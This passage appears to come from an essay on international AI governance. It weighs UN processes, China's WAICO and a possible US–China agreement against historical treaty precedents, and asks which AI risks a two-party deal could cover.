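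People and organisations sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Dialogue, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with developing and using AI) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A universal agreement on severe risks would therefore probably have to offer poorer countries something in return, as the NPT did with civilian nuclear technology.

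The UN process had produced no binding rules by late 2026. The chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue on AI, published in September, recorded disagreement over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the next Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. They must seek agreement on priority areas before the September 2027 review of the UN's wider digital plans.

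The UN Security Council can bind all states, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. So even AI rules imposed on all states through the Council would need both the United States and China to accept them.

China has founded its own international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the organisation, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and describes WAICO as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. Xinhua's *29 countries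 sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) emphasises the organisation's commitment to the purposes of the UN Charter.

WAICO's members would decide its policies, but so far the agreement commits them only to broad aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and doesn't limit models or chips. Of the founders named in these reports, only China builds leading models or makes advanced AI chips. Its compute and models give it something to offer the others, and Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. WAICO could help China spread its technology and standards, but it could not restrain frontier development without the United States and the main chip suppliers.

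China's support for broad forums is also partly a response to American policy. According to Just Security, Beijing's image as a champion of multilateralism took shape in direct opposition to US export controls. But the two governments have made their few specific commitments directly to each other.

### The legitimacy objection

Critics of a two-power agreement object that two governments would set rules for everyone, perhaps to protect their lead. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, makes a similar case in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She contrasts the UN panel with a G7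 summit where heads of government sat with technology executives while the rest of the world looked on.

The MIRI draft shows that the concern is reasonable. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and training data to the technical body, which would share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. The company could start only if an American and a Chinese inspector both approved. France would have no vote unless the two powers admitted it to the council. Companies could keep using large models they had already trained, but newcomers could not legally build equal ones. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit, most of them American or Chinese.

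The draft would also place a heavy burden on the two leaders, however, since it would stop their own frontier training and end the American lead. This suggests judging whether a proposal is about safety or advantage by who bears most of the burden. It falls mostly on others if a limit is set just above what the leaders have already built, and mostly on the leaders if a limit or safety test holds back their next models.

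Defenders of a small agreement reply that it is faster to reach and can widen later. The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere supports them. After years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text in less than two weeks in July 1963, and more than 100 other countries signed within months. But France and China, which still wanted to test, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, with China continuing until 1980. A small agreement can spread quickly among states that give up little by joining, but it may not bring in the few states whose participation matters most.

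The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a more encouraging precedent for outsiders. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and other states then won stronger terms on civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. Many of those states now complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. States that join an AI agreement late would be wise to get written commitments, with dates, for the benefits they are promised.

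The AI talks so far give little support to the claim that two parties move faster. The United States and China took almost three years to get from their first promise of talks to an agreement on a warning channel. The UN set up its panel, published a report and held its first Dialogue within about a year. But the UN has agreed on much less, and its next important date is September 2027. By then, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as the best American ones of late 2026.

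Finlay's preferred precedent is civil aviation, for which governments created a global agency in 1944. Every country controls its own airspace and could refuse to let foreign planes in, so the leading aviation powers needed every country's consent. Few countries can keep foreign AI out in the same way, so they have little power to insist on a say in an AI agreement, even though they have a fair claim to one.

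How much consent the United States and China need from others depends on whom they restrict. If they only promise to test their own models and warn each other of accidents, other countries lose nothing and probably become safer. If they decide who may buy chips or train models elsewhere, other countries have much stronger grounds to object, and the two powers also need their help much more in practice.

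### Which risks two parties could cover

A two-party agreement is best suited to accidents with the most capable AI agents, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all of those agents. The two governments could require tests and warn each other without any other state's permission. They should also warn third countries whose networks are at risk, which would be a small burden.

If only the United States and China tested new models before release, the tests would cover the most dangerous capabilities for perhaps one to three years, until developers elsewhere reached the same level. South Korea, France and Britain would be sensible early additions to the agreement because they have their own developers or testing institutes, and bringing them in before they catch up would be easier than asking them to stop afterwards.

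An agreement on military AI between the United States and China can reduce the danger of a war between them, but not the danger of a mistaken launch by Russia or of a war between India and Pakistan that starts with a faulty warning system.

An agreement to prevent terrorism and crime would need more partners because attackers can choose where to operate. A contributor to ChinaFile suggests that the United States and China could begin by agreeing to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone might use to build a dangerous virus. Companies in both countries sell synthetic DNA, so an agreement would help. But a terrorist who failed a check in either country could order from a supplier in a third, so every country with such suppliers would eventually have to apply the same checks.

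A limit on AI training needs the most partners. The United States and China could start one on their own, and it might hold for a year or two. To maintain it longer, they would need Taiwan to help count new chips, the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines from new factories, countries that host data centers, such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, to admit inspectors, and the next group of developers to accept the same limit.
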